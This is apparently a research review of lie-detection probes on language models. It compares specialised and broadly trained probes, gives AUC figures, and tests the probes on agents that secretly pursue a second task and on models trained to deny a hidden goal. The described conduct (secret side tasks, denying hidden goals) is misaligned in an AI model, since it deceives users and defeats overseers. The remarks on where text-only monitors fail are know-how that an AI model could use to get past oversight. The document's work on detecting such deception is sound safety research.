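Researchers disagree about whether to build one general lie detector or several specialised ones. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for specialised probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with about 200 simple facts, using a different pair of honest and dishonest instructions for each probe. Some pairs targeted a particular type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The team then tested the probes on ten datasets.

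| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is too favourable, because the researchers tried all the specialised probes on each dataset and reported the best. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the advantage is real. On synthetic data for 16 types of deception, the probe designed for each type beat the standard probe in 12 cases. But choosing the right probe still requires labelled examples or advance knowledge of how the model will lie. Even the best specialised probes were far behind probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

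Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the case for breadth in *Telling FIBS*. Their FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples. In almost all of the transcripts, the model's statement can be checked against something earlier in the conversation or against common knowledge. The researchers trained both linear probes and more complex ones that combine several layers and many words.

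They tested the probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the one a user had requested. On two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best language models monitoring the agents' actions. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the training data reached 153,000 transcripts.

This is much stronger evidence of transfer than a joint probe's score on its own domains, because the agents' transcripts look very different from the training data. The comparison with the monitors is less clear, because the probes read the activations of a model that had seen the instructions to pursue the secret task, and the monitors couldn't see those instructions. The researchers partly controlled for this by counting the steps an agent took before it began the secret task as harmless. They also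 compared follow-up questions for the probes on the test benchmarks, and used a more specific question on BashArena, which raised most AUCs there by 0.03 or more.

A detector with a high AUC can also miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. At thresholds that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless steps in SHADE-Arena, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 73.0% of the steps after an agent had begun its secret task, compared with 64.5% for Kimi K3 and 45.6% for Nemotron-3 Ultra. The researchers set those thresholds on the test data, so the false alarm rate could be quite different on other data.

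Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that had been trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. A monitor that reads only the text can't detect these lies, because the same denial could be true from another model. The probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. Further tests suggest that the last model may not have believed it had the goal in that situation. However, asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

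These results don't rule out specialised probes. The "single probe" that Natarajan and colleagues found inadequate was trained on a couple of hundred facts and one pair of instructions, so their study provides little evidence about a detector trained on 150,000 varied transcripts. Broad training looks like the better starting point for a company that doesn't know how its models might lie. If the company is worried about one type of lie and has good examples of it, it can add a probe for that type. It should then test both detectors on kinds of lie left out of the training data, using different prompt formats for each kind so that a shared template can't produce the result.
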